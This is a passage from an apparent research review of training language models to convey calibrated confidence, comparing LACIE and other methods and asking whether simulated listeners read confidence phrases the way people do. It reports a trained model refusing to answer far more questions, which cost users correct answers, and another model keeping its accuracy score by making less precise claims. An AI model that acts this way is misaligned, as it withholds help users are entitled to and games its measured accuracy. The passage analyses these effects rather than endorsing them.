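LACIE reduces helpfulness the most. After training, Mistral 7B gave no answer to 25% of trivia questions, up from 1%, and the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 55% to 45%. This is a likely result of the training, which ranks a wrong answer that the listener rejects as highly as a right answer that the listener accepts. The model tended to leave harder questions unanswered. Before training, it had answered only 33% of those questions correctly, compared with 62% of the rest. Even so, users lose about eight right answers per 100 questions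 because the model doesn't answer. Accuracy fell less for the chat version of Llama 3 70B, from 74% to 73%.

LACIE also taught the model to sound more authoritative when it was right. When answering a question about the month of the Pearl Harbor attack, the model included "Duh" in its reasoning. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that users may find this off-putting.

The other methods did not clearly reduce accuracy, but a model can stay accurate while saying less. Band and colleagues' model wrote biographies in which 47% of claims were accurate, against 40% for the accuracy-trained model, partly because it made less precise claims. When asked about the name for elements that are part metal and part nonmetal, it offered three options and concluded that it was sure such a term existed.

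### Does a simulated listener read like a person?

If a simulated listener reads phrases differently from people, training could teach a model to communicate well with other models and badly with its users. Band and colleagues' data give some reason to worry. When two crowdworkers read the same paragraphs by the trained model, their confidence estimates had a correlation of 0.89, but the correlation between crowdworkers and Claude was only 0.63. Even 0.63 may overstate the agreement, because the researchers told people to read literally and dropped five of the original 15 crowdworkers for agreeing too little with Claude.

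Yeh and colleagues' results are more exposed to this problem because the three models that judged the rewritten answers also supplied the meanings of the phrases. If all three assigned 90% to "likely" and people assigned it 70%, the method would look well calibrated when it was not. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with human ratings, but the models' instructions included average human ratings from the same collection. The correlation could also be high even if the models rated every phrase as 15 points too strong, the kind of bias that *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* found.

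However, both methods that used a simulated listener in training and were then tested on people still worked. Band and colleagues' model had almost the same calibration error with human readers (0.12) as with Claude (0.11). LACIE's training made right answers easier to tell from wrong ones for people as well as for its simulated listener. Most models in Belem and colleagues' study also interpreted probability phrases much as people do. An imperfect simulated listener can still be useful in training, as long as it usually ranks phrases in the same order as people do.

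However, the successful tests were relatively easy in this respect. Band and colleagues' readers mostly saw percentages, and LACIE's listeners could often rely on strong signals, such as an admission that the model had little confidence. Neither test shows that simulated listeners and people agree about intermediate phrases such as "I think" and "probably", which people often interpret differently. Using the mapper as the listener would bring training closer to the average human reading, but the mapper gives each sentence a single score, so it can't represent readers who differ from that average.
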